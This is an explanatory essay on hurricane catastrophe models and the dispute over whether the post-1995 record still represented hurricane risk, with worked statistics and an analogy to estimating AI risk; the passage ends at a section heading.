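# Forecasting AI risk when the historical record stops being representative: what the hurricane-model dispute teaches

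## How a historical record becomes a risk estimate

Insurers use catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of many possible disasters, to estimate the chance and size of the losses they would have to pay. The American hurricane models start from a list of the storms that have reached the United States coast since 1900. For about twenty years, the firms that build them treated the average of that list as the best guide to the coming year. In 2006, after the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the leading firms released models that forecast more storms than the average for the next five years. Scientists, regulators, insurers and consumer groups then argued over whether the old record still described the risk. Estimating the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do is difficult for a similar reason, because developers keep replacing the systems whose accidents and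 misuse make up the record.

### Why insurers cannot price hurricanes from past claims

A car insurer can set prices from its own claims because thousands of small accidents add up to a similar total each year. Hurricane losses are much less regular. In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Karen Clark (1986) explained to actuaries that severe storms strike any one stretch of coast so rarely that loss data are sparse, and that between storms people move in, building codes change and repairs cost more. She gave the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates of the losses from a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion, more than six times the inflation-adjusted figure.

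Clark also described how a quiet spell misleads insurers. Property insurers in a dangerous area earn good profits as long as no storm comes. Those profits attract competitors, and competition pushes the part of the premium meant for catastrophes towards zero. When a storm arrives, insurers don't have the money to cover the claims.

Hurricane Andrew bore this out on August 24, 1992, when it struck near Homestead, south of Miami. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that it was one of only four hurricanes since 1900 to hit the US mainland at category 5, the top of the wind scale, and that it left about a quarter of a million people homeless. The Actuary's *Cat Modeling* (2025) recounts that the industry's rule of thumb had been to estimate the maximum loss by doubling the largest past one. That was Hurricane Hugo's $4 billion in 1989, so insurers typically assumed a maximum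 of about $8 billion. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), the modelling firm Clark had founded in 1987, estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The industry was sceptical, as Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, recalled. Insured losses came to about $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers became insolvent, an AIR executive told the trade publication Insurance & Technology.

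Clark did not treat Hurricane Andrew as a freak event. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), she pointed out that Hugo's winds had been nearly as strong, but Hugo had hit Charleston, and the Miami area had almost four times as many people. Florida had also seen few hurricanes in the preceding twenty years, and insurers had mistaken this short quiet period for normal. The proposed remedy was to base prices on the whole record of storms.

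### The institutions

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, took up the models soon after Andrew. Before the hurricane, they had worked from statewide totals and had little idea where the insured buildings were, a broker told Business Insurance for *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). According to PreventionWeb's *Catastrophe modeling*, the three leading modeling firms were AIR, in Boston; Risk Management Solutions (RMS), with offices in California and London; and EQECAT, their main competitor.

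Each American state regulates its own insurance market and can limit what insurers charge households. Florida law requires rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate. To help meet that requirement, in 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, an independent panel of experts that evaluates the models.

### The four parts of a model

Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood of RMS divide a catastrophe model into four modules in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (2007). Clark's 1986 program was an early catastrophe model and is easy to follow because it is simple.

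The stochastic, or chance-based, module generates the storms. For each simulated year, Clark's program randomly drew how many hurricanes would come ashore, using a distribution she had fitted to the 113 that did so between 1900 and 1985, and then drew a place on the coast for each one. Some stretches had no hurricane on record, which is poor evidence that none can strike there, so Clark averaged each stretch's count with those of its neighbours. The program then drew each storm's central pressure (the lower the pressure, the stronger the wind), the distance from its centre to its strongest winds, its forward speed and its angle of approach. Clark admitted that meteorologists set the limits on these values "somewhat subjectively". Expert judgment was therefore in the models from the start, though hers based the number of storms on the historical record.

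The hazard module calculates each storm's wind speeds on the ground, which fall with distance from the strongest winds and with time after landfall, when the storm's centre reaches the coast. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into damage, measured as a share of each building's value, based on the building's construction and age. Last, the financial module applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance contracts to calculate how much of the damage each company pays.

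Clark ran 2,000 simulated years, whereas current catalogues hold 10,000 to 100,000. The extra years smooth the results, but they add no information about how often hurricanes strike. That frequency still comes from about a century of observations, or from somebody's judgment of how to read them. Nobody can check the simulated distribution of losses directly. Clark conceded that there were no actual data to compare it with, and that a modeller could test only the assumptions that went into it.

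### From a yearly rate to a chance of loss

The long-term rate is the average yearly number of landfalls since 1900. Lonfat and colleagues give it as 1.70 hurricanes a year for the period to 2005, of which 0.66 were major hurricanes, meaning category 3, 4 or 5, with sustained winds of at least 111 miles per hour. To turn a rate into a probability, modellers commonly use the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of exactly k events in a year is

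P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k (with 0! equal to 1). For no events at all the formula reduces to e^(−λ). With λ = 0.66 that is 0.52, so the chance of at least one major landfall in a year is 1 − 0.52, or about 48%. It is lower than 66% because some years have several: the chance of exactly one is 34%, of two 11%, and of three or more about 3%. For rare events the difference disappears. A rate of 0.01 a year gives a chance of 0.995%, which is why people often quote a small hazard, the expected number of events in a year, as if it were a probability.

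The Poisson distribution is convenient, but Clark used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more bunching, and found that it fitted the yearly counts well. In her fit, the variance is about a quarter larger than the mean, whereas a Poisson distribution would make them equal, so very busy and very quiet years are somewhat more common.

The simulated losses yield two standard results. The average annual loss is the mean over all simulated years, and an insurer needs to collect at least that much each year to break even over the long run. The exceedance probability curve gives, for each size of loss, the chance that a year's losses will be at least that large. *What Is AAL*, published by AIR's parent company, Verisk, gives an example with ten simulated years and losses, in millions of dollars, of 25, 0, 17, 34, 99, 67, 0, 31, 55 and 29. The average annual loss is about $36 million.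 Three of the ten years have losses of $55 million or more, so the estimated chance of a loss that large in any year is 30%.

Real curves have much longer tails. For a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured property, Clark's model gave an average annual loss of $9 million and a 1% chance, each year, of losing more than $118 million. Losses are well below the average in most years and many times higher in a few. A short record will therefore usually understate the average for this kind of peril, because the worst years are missing from it.

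All of these figures depend directly on the yearly rate. If the rate rises by a third and the added storms resemble the old ones, the average annual loss, before insurance terms are applied, also rises by a third.

### Stationarity, and how a record stops being representative

A record is representative when the conditions that produced it are close enough to those of the period someone wants to forecast. Using the long-term rate requires a stronger assumption, called stationarity, that the process behind the events keeps the same average rate and spread over time. Clark stated this assumption plainly, writing that her storm variables had "stable (time independent)" probability distributions. She used current buildings and property values but kept the storm distributions fixed. Her method therefore corrected for the changes in property that had made the old claims data unreliable, but it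 didn't account for the possibility that the storms themselves might change.

Changes in what is exposed to storms are the easiest kind to correct for, because people can count houses, but the correction is still large. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024) reports that Florida's population grew by an average of 2.3% a year between 1970 and 2022. At that rate it more than tripled, so a storm that repeated a 1970 track would now hit a much more populous state.

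Measurement methods also change, and the effects are easy to mistake for changes in the weather. Routine aircraft patrols began in 1944 but left about half of the Atlantic unwatched. Daily satellite images followed in 1966. Landsea, in *How many tropical cyclones have there been each year in the Atlantic*, attributes a later jump in short-lived storms largely to better monitoring. Landfalls are harder to miss, so the insurers' record covers landfalls since 1900. But a storm's strength at landfall is still an estimate. Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Clark insisted that it was a category 4 storm, but the official list now has it as a category 5.

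The National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S.* lists 72 major hurricanes from 1901 to 2024, or 0.58 a year rather than the RMS figure of 0.66. This lowers the yearly chance of at least one from 48% to 44%. Most of the drop comes from how people have counted and classified the same storms, and little of it from quieter weather. Combining the same table with the year-by-year list in NOAA's *All U.S. Hurricanes* (2011) gives 63 major hurricanes from 1901 to 2005, or 0.60 a year, whereas the RMS figure implies about 70 over those years.

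The hardest case is a change in the process itself. Lonfat and colleagues accepted that the long-term average works as long as there is no trend and no sign of an extended busy or quiet period, but they argued that the record did not meet these conditions. From 1970 to 1994, an average of 1.2 hurricanes a year made landfall, 0.5 of them major. Over the twelve years to 2006, the averages were 2.2 and about 0.85. The averages alone cannot show whether such swings reflect a real change in the climate or chance variation in small numbers.

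### The seasons of 2004 and 2005

Two years of damage made the question urgent. NOAA lists six hurricanes that brought hurricane-force winds to the United States coast in 2004, three of them major, and six more in 2005, four of them major. (The centres of two of the twelve stayed offshore.) Charley, Frances, Ivan and Jeanne cost insurers about $20.5 billion in 2004, and Allstate's chief executive said they had "wiped out all the profits" its Florida unit had made since Andrew (Insurance Journal, 2004). In 2005, Katrina overtook Andrew as the costliest natural disaster in American history. The number of storms was only part of the problem. Katrina did more damage by flooding than by wind, and the NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)* lists other effects that modellers have since had to include, such as the rise in repair costs when many buildings need work at once.

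If the long-term rate of 0.66 major landfalls a year still held, the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 1 in 200 of four or more in a given year, and about 1 in 2,300 of seven or more in a given pair of years. The second figure exaggerates how surprising the two seasons were, because people singled them out only after they had happened. The record from 1900 to 2005 contains 105 overlapping pairs of years, and the chance that at least one of them would have seven or more major landfalls is a little under 5%. Bunching of the kind Clark found would raise that chance. The two seasons were therefore unusual enough to cast doubt on the old rate, but they could also have been bad luck at an unchanged rate.

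The insurers who failed in 1992 had relied too much on recent experience, and the remedy was to use the long record. After 2005, RMS and others worried that the long record had become misleading. Both worries can be sound, because old data improve a risk estimate unless the process that produced them has changed, in which case they make it worse. An insurer in 2005 could not directly observe whether the process had changed.

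### The same question for AI

An AI risk estimate, like a hurricane estimate, is the yearly chance of a stated harm. An example is the chance that, within the next twelve months, an AI agent acting without its operator's approval disables a hospital's computer network. The estimate has to specify the harm, the period and the systems it covers, or nobody can later judge how good it was. The arithmetic above turns a count of past incidents into such an estimate. Two incidents in four years give a rate of 0.5 a year, and so about a 39% chance of at least one in the next year.

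The count is hard to turn into a rate. Those two events came from weaker systems than the ones most users will have within a year or so. Exposure grows as companies give AI systems more tasks and wider access, and the count also changes when a law or a company changes what gets reported. Hurricane modellers face these three kinds of change one at a time, over decades, but with AI all three can happen between one year's count and the next.

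It is also hard to tell whether the old record puts the risk too low or too high. A more capable system can do damage that an earlier one could not, and the old record shows none of that harm however dangerous the new system is. A newer system may also make fewer of the mistakes that filled the old record, and then the old rate is too high. Physics helps less here than it does with storms. The Actuary's article notes that hurricane modellers can use equations of motion to explore events nobody has seen, whereas terrorism, lawsuits and the spread of disease depend on how people think and behave. Harm from AI also depends on people, and on systems whose behaviour their own developers cannot derive from equations. Hurricane modellers also had a century of landfalls from which to work out the old rate before they asked whether it still applied, but there is no old rate for the gravest harms from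 AI.

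## Statistical evidence: how much of the old record to keep

At the end of 2005, a hurricane modeller could start from the long-term average of 1.70 landfalls a year or the average of 2.18 over the eleven years from 1995. If conditions in the Atlantic changed in the mid-1990s, most of the long record doesn't reflect current conditions. But the recent record has only eleven seasons, so a single one can shift its average a lot. Replacing a season of two landfalls with one of six raises an eleven-year average by 0.36 and a 106-year average by only 0.04.

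An average taken from the wrong conditions is biased, meaning it would miss the true rate even with endless data. An average of a few years has high variance, because another eleven years of the same climate could easily give a different figure. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a biased forecast can have a lower error than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough.

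### Deriving the best mix

Jewson, Casey and Penzer (2005), in *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, worked out which blend of old and recent years gives the smallest mean squared error. Jewson was an RMS employee at the time, but the paper states that the research was not part of the job. Their deliberately simple model assumes that landfalls follow a Poisson distribution with one constant rate from 1900 to 1994 and another from 1995 to 2005, and that 2006 belongs to the later period. The aim is to estimate the rate for 2006. Even if that rate were known exactly, the actual count would scatter around it by about 1.5 storms.

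Let λ₁ be the true rate in the recent period, which has n₁ = 11 years, and λ₂ the true rate in the old period, which has n₂ = 95. A₁ and A₂ are the averages that people actually observed in the two periods. The forecast F gives a weight w to the recent average and the rest to the old one:

F = w × A₁ + (1 − w) × A₂

Only the old years contribute bias. Their rate differs from the target rate by d = λ₁ − λ₂, and they carry a weight of 1 − w, so the squared bias is (1 − w)² × d².

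Both periods contribute variance. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its rate, and averaging over n years divides the variance by n. Weighting an average by w multiplies its variance by w². Adding up the bias and variance gives

mean squared error = w² × λ₁/n₁ + (1 − w)² × (λ₂/n₂ + d²)

Raising w makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The total is at its lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when w × λ₁/n₁ = (1 − w) × (λ₂/n₂ + d²). Solving for w gives

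w = (λ₂/n₂ + d²) / (λ₁/n₁ + λ₂/n₂ + d²)

Using the recent average alone gives a squared error of λ₁/n₁, and using the old average alone gives λ₂/n₂ + d². Each average thus gets a weight proportional to the other's squared error.

Nobody knows the true rates, so Jewson and colleagues use the observed averages instead. The recent period had 24 landfalls, or 2.18 a year, and the old one had 156, or 1.64 a year. The gap is 0.54 and its square is 0.291. The noise terms are 2.18/11 = 0.198 and 1.64/95 = 0.017. The weight on the recent years is therefore 0.308/0.506 = 0.609, and the forecast is 0.609 × 2.18 + 0.391 × 1.64 = 1.97 landfalls a year.

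| Forecast | Landfalls a year | Bias (shortfall) | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent years only (1995–2005) | 2.18 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Whole record (1900–2005) | 1.70 | 0.484 | 0.127 | 0.500 |
| Best mix | 1.97 | 0.211 | 0.276 | 0.347 |

The mix cuts the error by 22% compared with the recent average and by 31% compared with the whole record. The recent average has only a slightly smaller error than the whole record, and its error would have been larger if the gap between the periods had been below 0.48 instead of 0.54. Jewson and colleagues calculated all these errors from the model's assumptions, so the figures in the table depend on those assumptions being right.

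### The weight is also an estimate

The formula uses the true gap between the two rates, which the observed gap estimates poorly. The standard error of the observed gap is the square root of 0.198 + 0.017, or 0.46, which is nearly as large as the gap.

Noise also inflates the squared gap, because two averages drawn from the same unchanged climate would still differ by chance, and the square of that difference is always positive. Here the inflation averages 0.216. Subtracting it from 0.291 leaves 0.076, and using that in the formula lowers the weight on the recent years from 0.61 to 0.32 and the forecast from 1.97 to 1.81. This correction is rough too, since it uses the same few storms, but it suggests that the published weight on the recent years is too high. Jewson and colleagues acknowledged that their weight could be "rather different from the best value" and that this would probably reduce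 the benefit of mixing.

Small changes in the data also affect the results. Jewson, Penzer and Casey (2006) repeated the calculation a year later, after the official database had gained one storm before 1995 and the 2005 season had ended with one more landfall than they had guessed. Those two storms, out of 182, moved the weight from 0.609 to 0.660 and the forecast from 1.97 to 2.06.

The sequel dealt mainly with stronger hurricanes, the ones that bankrupt insurers. If all rates fall by the same factor, the squared gap shrinks faster than the noise, so the formula gives old data more weight. In the limit of very rare events, the weight on the recent years falls to 0.08. For major hurricanes, the actual counts gave a weight of 0.52 and a forecast of 0.77 landfalls a year, compared with 0.65 for the whole record.

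The method failed for category 5 storms. Three had made landfall before 1995 but none in the eleven years since, so the estimated recent rate was zero. A Poisson process with a rate of zero has no variance, so the formula treated the recent estimate as certain, gave it all the weight and forecast that no category 5 hurricane would ever make landfall. Jewson and colleagues rejected the result and proposed Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate and so do not put the rate at zero just because no storms were recorded. The original method would fail in the same way for any harm that the latest AI systems have not yet caused.

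### Whether the higher rate would last

In the model, next year is certain to resemble the recent years, and the weight of 0.61 reflects only how few of those years there are. Binter, Jewson and colleagues (2006), in another paper of the series, warned against reading it as a 61% chance that the busy period will continue. Anyone who doubts that the busy period will last has to include that doubt separately. With a 30% chance of a return to the old rate, for example, the forecast becomes 0.7 × 1.97 + 0.3 × 1.64 = 1.87.

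The old record offers some evidence of how long busy periods last. Binter and colleagues divided it into four periods, using break years from earlier research, and found averages of 1.77 landfalls a year for 1900–1942, 1.95 for 1943–1964, 1.27 for 1965–1994 and 2.27 for 1995–2005. The earlier busy period lasted 22 years. If the new one lasted as long, it would run to about 2016, well past the end of any five-year forecast made in 2006. But one completed busy period is weak evidence of how long the next will last.

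When Binter and colleagues let each period have its own weight, the best mix put 47% on 1995–2005, 43% on 1943–1964, 9% on 1900–1942 and nothing on 1965–1994, and gave a forecast of 2.09. A sixty-year-old season could be worth more than one from the 1980s because its value depended on how closely its conditions matched the present. They tried eight models and had no objective way to choose among them. Six of the eight gave forecasts between 2.06 and 2.11, but this agreement is no evidence that the busy period would continue, because all eight assumed it would.

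Khare and Jewson (2005), in the first paper of the series, made no assumptions about busy or quiet periods. They predicted each year's landfalls from the average of the previous n years and looked for the n that would have worked best. On data from 1940 to 2004, the best window was six years. They then shuffled the order of the years 2,000 times, which removes any busy or quiet periods, and only two of the shuffled series had a best window shorter than six years. With data starting in 1900, the best window was 20 years, and across 41 starting years it ranged from 6 to 28.

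This supports giving extra weight to recent years, but less strongly than the shuffling test implies. A 64-year window on 65 years of data leaves only one year to predict, 2004, which had an exceptional number of landfalls. The longest windows did badly partly because the series happened to end that year. Khare and Jewson also assumed that a window that had worked in the past would keep working.

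### The choice of 1995

Someone who searches a random series for a jump in its average will usually find one. The case for splitting the record at 1995 therefore depends on how people chose that year.

Jewson and Penzer (2006), in *An objective change-point analysis of historical Atlantic hurricane numbers*, searched for such jumps, which statisticians call change-points, in the number of hurricanes across the whole Atlantic basin. They tried every possible set of break years at least ten years apart and scored each set by how well the resulting averages predicted years left out of the calculation, because adding breaks always improves the fit to the years used to calculate the averages. The best set had four breaks, at 1931/32, 1947/48, 1969/70 and 1994/95. The same search on 100 random reorderings of the data found an average of 4.5 breaks, so finding four breaks was not evidence that the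 jumps were real. But the typical prediction error was 2.31 hurricanes on the real data and at least 2.41 on every reordered series, so the Atlantic did have busy and quiet periods, although Jewson and Penzer stressed that they had not proved any single break year.

Elsner and colleagues had already found a break at 1995 in a study of major Atlantic hurricanes published in 2000, so the choice of that year did not come from the 2004 and 2005 seasons. But people did choose it by looking at hurricane counts. Nzerem, Jewson and Laepple (2006) pointed out in *Change-point detection in the historical hurricane number time-series* that testing whether basin counts rose after 1994 therefore uses the same data twice, once to pick the year and once to test it. This makes the 0.03% chance they calculated for an accidental rise misleading.

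For landfalls, they compared 1970–1994 with 1995–2005 and found a 3.6% chance of a difference that large if the rate had not changed. They considered this a fair test because the break year came from basin data, not landfalls. But the test is not fully independent, since landfalling storms are also basin storms. The comparison also starts in 1970, which the basin search had identified as the start of a quiet period. If it starts in 1900 instead, as in the forecast of 1.97, the same kind of test gives a chance of about 18%.

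A direct search of the landfall series also finds no break in 1995. *An objective change point analysis of landfalling historical Atlantic hurricane numbers* (Jewson and Penzer, 2006) found that a constant rate predicted landfalls about as well as any set of breaks. The best single break was a drop in the rate in 1956, and none of the best sets included 1995, even when the search allowed six breaks. Jewson and Penzer still thought it more likely that there was too little data to reveal real changes than that there were none.

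### The flat landfall record

Pielke, in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009), drew the opposite conclusion from the same flat series. The four 27-year periods from 1901 to 2008 had 48, 54, 37 and 48 hurricane landfalls. Normalized damage, an estimate of what each past storm would have cost if it had struck present-day property, also showed no trend since 1900.

Pielke argued that the rise in the number of Atlantic storms was weak evidence about what was happening at the coast. From 1966 to 2008, the correlation between the year's named storms (tropical storms and hurricanes together) and its landfalling hurricanes was 0.46, so named storms accounted for about 21% of the variation in landfalls. Pielke also found that storm activity had increased in the far eastern Atlantic, while activity near the coast had followed much the same course as landfalls. Even a perfect forecast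 of the basin total, multiplied by a fixed landfall share, would have predicted landfalls better than the historical average in only five of the nine years from 2000 to 2008.

Nzerem and colleagues, two of them at RMS, had already offered an explanation for the flat record. They simulated 10,000 versions of the period from 1970 to 2005, each with a jump in the hurricane rate in 1995, from 5.04 to 8.45 a year in the basin and from 1.24 to 2.27 a year at landfall. At a 1% significance level, their test detected the jump in the basin 84% of the time, but the 83% increase at landfall only 37% of the time. Landfalls would have had to nearly triple, to about 3.5 a year, for the test to have a 90% chance of detecting the jump. Jumps are harder to detect at landfall because only about one Atlantic hurricane in four reaches the United States. That makes any jump a quarter of the size but only halves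 the random scatter, which follows the square root of the count.

Similar arithmetic weakens the argument from the correlation. Suppose that every Atlantic hurricane had the same one-in-four chance of reaching the coast, and that the yearly number of hurricanes followed a Poisson distribution. The correlation between basin hurricanes and landfalls would then be the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. Pielke found 0.52 for hurricanes, excluding weaker named storms. A correlation that low is what we would expect if each hurricane's chance of landfall stayed constant. It makes the basin count a poor guide to any single year's landfalls, but it is no evidence that a lasting rise in the basin count has left landfalls unchanged.

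Whether more Atlantic hurricanes means more U.S. landfalls depends on the conversion rate, the share of those hurricanes that reach the United States. In *A relationship between all Atlantic hurricanes and those that make landfall*, Coughlin, Bellone and colleagues (2009), most of them also at RMS, estimated this rate at about 45% before 1948 and between 24% and 28% in each period since. They attributed the higher early figure to storms at sea that nobody had recorded, and found no evidence of change after 1948. In tests on past data, forecasts that assumed a constant conversion rate had the smallest errors. However, those tests overstated the method's accuracy because they assumed the forecaster knew about the 1995 jump as soon as it happened. Coughlin and colleagues also estimated that their test would miss a real change in the conversion rate at the 1995 break 47% of the time, so Pielke's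 explanation that the extra storms stayed far out at sea remained possible.

The disagreement matters most for major hurricanes. In *Predicting landfalling hurricane numbers from basin hurricane numbers*, Jewson, Laepple and colleagues (2007) reported that the recent number of major hurricanes was 88% above its long-term average in the basin but only 40% above it at landfall. Forecasting from landfalls gave 0.82 major landfalls a year, while converting a basin forecast at a constant rate gave 0.92. They thought the higher figure might be more reliable but noted that the difference was well within the margin of error.

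Pielke replied that a change nobody can detect has little practical importance. This is wrong for an insurer, whose losses depend on the actual rate of storms, whether or not a test detects a change in it. But failing to detect a rise is not evidence that one occurred. The simulations by Nzerem and colleagues show only that the flat record is compatible with a large increase, and it is equally compatible with no increase.

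Pielke's warning about the number of competing forecasts is harder to answer. RMS researchers had published 20 models whose predictions for the following years ranged from 8% below the historical average to 43% above it. With a spread that wide, at least one model was almost certain to predict better than the historical average, and it would take decades to tell whether it had done so by skill (a real improvement over a simple baseline) or by luck. To show how easily chance produces a pattern, Pielke reported a correlation of 0.33 between goals scored in the English FA Cup final and damage from that year's hurricanes. Pielke advised decision makers to start from the historical record and to label any departure from it as a hedge.

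### The wider dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists were having the same argument on a larger scale. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) declared that planners could no longer assume that rivers vary within fixed limits. They noted that the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, and that planners had to make decisions that would hold for decades. Milly and colleagues wanted engineers to use models in which the probabilities of floods and droughts change over time.

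Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) subtitled their reply, *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, "Stationarity is immortal!" A year later, in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argued that people were using "nonstationarity" as another word for change. A stationary process changes all the time, but its statistical description stays fixed. They proposed that forecasters keep a stationary model, with a spread wide enough to cover every source of change, unless someone can predict the change from a known cause. If the past change has a known cause, such as a growing city, forecasters should first adjust the old observations to future conditions, as Clark's 1986 hurricane program did for property.

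The two sides of the hurricane dispute disagree less than they appear to. A stationary model can include busy and quiet periods that last for decades, so in the middle of a busy period it will still predict more storms than average for the next year. The practical difference is in the longer term, because the stationary model's forecast eventually returns to the old average and the forecast from a model with a permanent jump does not.

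Serinaldi and Kilsby made the most practical objection in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), arguing that a model that changes over time can add more uncertainty than it removes when the modeller has to guess the form of the change from the data. In the hurricane case, if the landfall rate had stayed at 1.70 throughout, putting 61% of the weight on the recent years would give a typical error of 0.24 landfalls a year, about twice the 0.13 from using the whole record. If the rate did jump to 2.18, the same weighting cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.35. A modeller who thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore prefer this weighting, because it reduces squared error in the second case by more than it increases it in the first.

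In a 2009 article for the newsletter of GEWEX, an international research programme on the water cycle, Pielke accepted that the climate could no longer be treated as stationary. He thought this made forecasting harder, because a method that has proved its skill may stop working as the climate changes. He recommended decisions that turn out acceptably across a wide range of futures. An insurer could follow this advice by checking that it would survive with either 1.6 or 2.3 landfalls a year. But a premium is a single price, and a catastrophe model needs a single rate to calculate it. RMS turned to a panel of hurricane scientists for that rate.

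## Expert judgment: the 2005 hurricane panel and its successors

RMS had a reason to look beyond statistics. In 2000, the hurricane climatologist Jim Elsner and a colleague used the historical record to forecast landfalls up to 2005 and gave less than a 3% chance of fifteen or more. The 2004 and 2005 seasons alone brought hurricane-force winds to the coast twelve times. Lonfat and colleagues cited this forecast as an example of how far a purely statistical method can err when the record contains unidentified breaks.

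RMS turned to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' numerical judgments. Analysts of earthquakes and other geological hazards used it routinely, but meteorologists rarely did. RMS wanted a five-year forecast, partly because El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, returns about that often, so its effect roughly averages out. Five years also covered most of insurers' capital decisions. Single-season forecasts could double from one year to the next, which made them too volatile for pricing.

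### The meeting in Bermuda

In mid-October 2005, RMS brought together four scientists who were in Bermuda for a conference on climate change. They were Elsner, of Florida State University; Kerry Emanuel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied how warming affects storms; Tom Knutson, a climate modeller at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA); and Mark Saunders, a seasonal forecaster at University College London. RMS asked them four questions:

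1. How many hurricanes, and how many major ones, would form in the Atlantic each year over the next five years?
2. How many of each would reach the United States?
3. How many would affect the Caribbean?
4. How much longer would the recent level of activity last?

Before the meeting, RMS sent the scientists the official Atlantic storm record, averages and standard deviations for various periods, and an explanation of how its model classified storms. RMS did not include how the model turned storm rates into financial losses. An RMS analyst calculated further statistics on request, and a mediator supplied by RMS introduced and clarified the questions. The scientists also brought their own analyses.

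All four thought that the Atlantic was busier than average and would stay so for at least 10 to 15 years. For the Atlantic as a whole, they agreed to give 90% of the weight to the average since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For major hurricanes, this gives

0.9 × 4.1 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 3.96

a year, which Lonfat and colleagues, probably working from unrounded averages, report as 3.9. The same mix gave 8.2 hurricanes of all strengths.

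The panel's weighting of recent years agrees well with the statistics. The average since 1950 includes the recent years, so the panel effectively gave them about 92% of the weight. The formula from Jewson and colleagues, applied to the same averages, gives them 91% for all hurricanes and 89% for major ones. The weights are high because the jump in the Atlantic count in 1995 was large compared with the noise. Both the formula and the panel's mix assume that the busy period continues.

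### From the Atlantic to the coast

For landfalls, each scientist estimated the chance that the coming rate would exceed certain benchmarks, such as the average since 1900 and the average since 1995. RMS assumed that landfalls follow a Poisson distribution and converted each answer into a yearly rate, roughly as follows. If an expert gives a 70% chance of at least nine landfalls in five years, which is just above the old average of 1.70 a year, the answer converts to a rate of about 2.1 a year, because a Poisson process with that rate produces nine or more landfalls in five years 70% of the time.

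RMS then averaged the implied rates across the experts and got about 2.1 landfalls a year, of which 0.9 were major. Several ways of averaging gave results within a few percentage points of one another. The new rates were 20% above the long-term rate for weaker hurricanes and 35% above it for major ones. The estimated chance of at least one major landfall in a year rose from 48% to 59%.

The panel's figure for all hurricanes puts about 60% of the weight on the years since 1995, if we use RMS's count of 2.4 landfalls a year for that period (a little higher than the count Jewson and colleagues used). The formula gave those years 61%. For major hurricanes, the panel's forecast of 0.9 landfalls a year is the average since 1995, so the panel gave the older record almost no weight. The formula relies more on old data for rarer storms, so it gave the recent years 52% and forecast 0.77.

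The panel may have had physical reasons for choosing a higher figure. Warm seas favour the strongest storms, and major hurricanes had increased more than weaker ones in the Atlantic. But judgment accounts for most of the gap between 0.77 and 0.9, and this is the figure that matters most for insured losses.

The reported precision is also hard to justify. Lonfat and colleagues give a spread of about 10% in the experts' assessments for all hurricanes and less than 5% for major ones. An average based on the ten major landfalls of 1995–2005 has a standard error of about 32%. The scientists had all looked at the same few storms, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how close their estimates were to the true rate.

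### Testing the second method

Lonfat and colleagues checked the panel's figure of 0.9 major hurricane landfalls a year by multiplying the 3.9 major hurricanes expected annually in the Atlantic by the conversion rate for storms of that strength. This rate has averaged about 27% since 1950, which gives 1.05 landfalls a year. They took this as confirmation of the panel's figure.

But the answer depends on the years used for the conversion rate. From 1995 to 2003, only about 10% of major Atlantic hurricanes made landfall in the United States at that strength. That share gives 3.9 × 0.10 = 0.39 landfalls a year, 41% below the long-term rate of 0.66. The panel's method combined a storm count based almost entirely on recent years with a long-term average conversion rate.

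| Major hurricanes in the Atlantic, a year | Conversion rate | Major landfalls, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 (panel's mix) | 27% (since 1950) | 1.05 |
| 3.9 (panel's mix) | 22% (1995–2005) | 0.86 |
| 3.9 (panel's mix) | 10% (1995–2003) | 0.39 |
| 2.7 (since 1950) | 27% (since 1950) | 0.73 |

The 10% is selective too, because it stops just before two seasons in which about half of the major hurricanes struck the coast. Over the full eleven years the share was 22%, which gives 0.86, close to the panel's number. But this agreement is no evidence for the panel's number, because the 22% is the recent landfall average divided by the recent Atlantic average. Multiplying it by almost the same Atlantic average just gives back the landfall average.

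There was a case for treating the Atlantic hurricane count differently from the conversion rate, the share of those hurricanes that make landfall, since the count had clearly jumped and Coughlin and colleagues later found no such change in the rate. Lonfat and colleagues expected the rate to settle between 20% and 30%, which gives 0.78 to 1.17 major landfalls a year.

The record from 1995 to 2003 still gave reason to suspect that the extra storms might be staying out at sea. About 30 major hurricanes formed, and three made landfall as major hurricanes. If each had a 27% chance of doing so, the expected number was eight, and the chance of three or fewer was about 2%. That result looks more surprising than it is because the nine years were chosen after the storms had been seen, and the eleven-year total of 10 landfalls, against an expected 12, is not unusual. The data could not settle whether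 the extra storms were staying out at sea, so a range that included that possibility would have been fairer than a single figure and a confirmation.

RMS also checked the panel's rate by drawing random samples from the Atlantic's busy phases, 1926–1969 and 1995–2005. These gave 2.1 landfalls a year, 0.83 of them major, which is close to the panel's figures. The panel's rate was therefore plausible for a busy phase, but the check provided no evidence that the phase would last, because sampling only busy years assumed that it would.

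### What the scientists said afterwards

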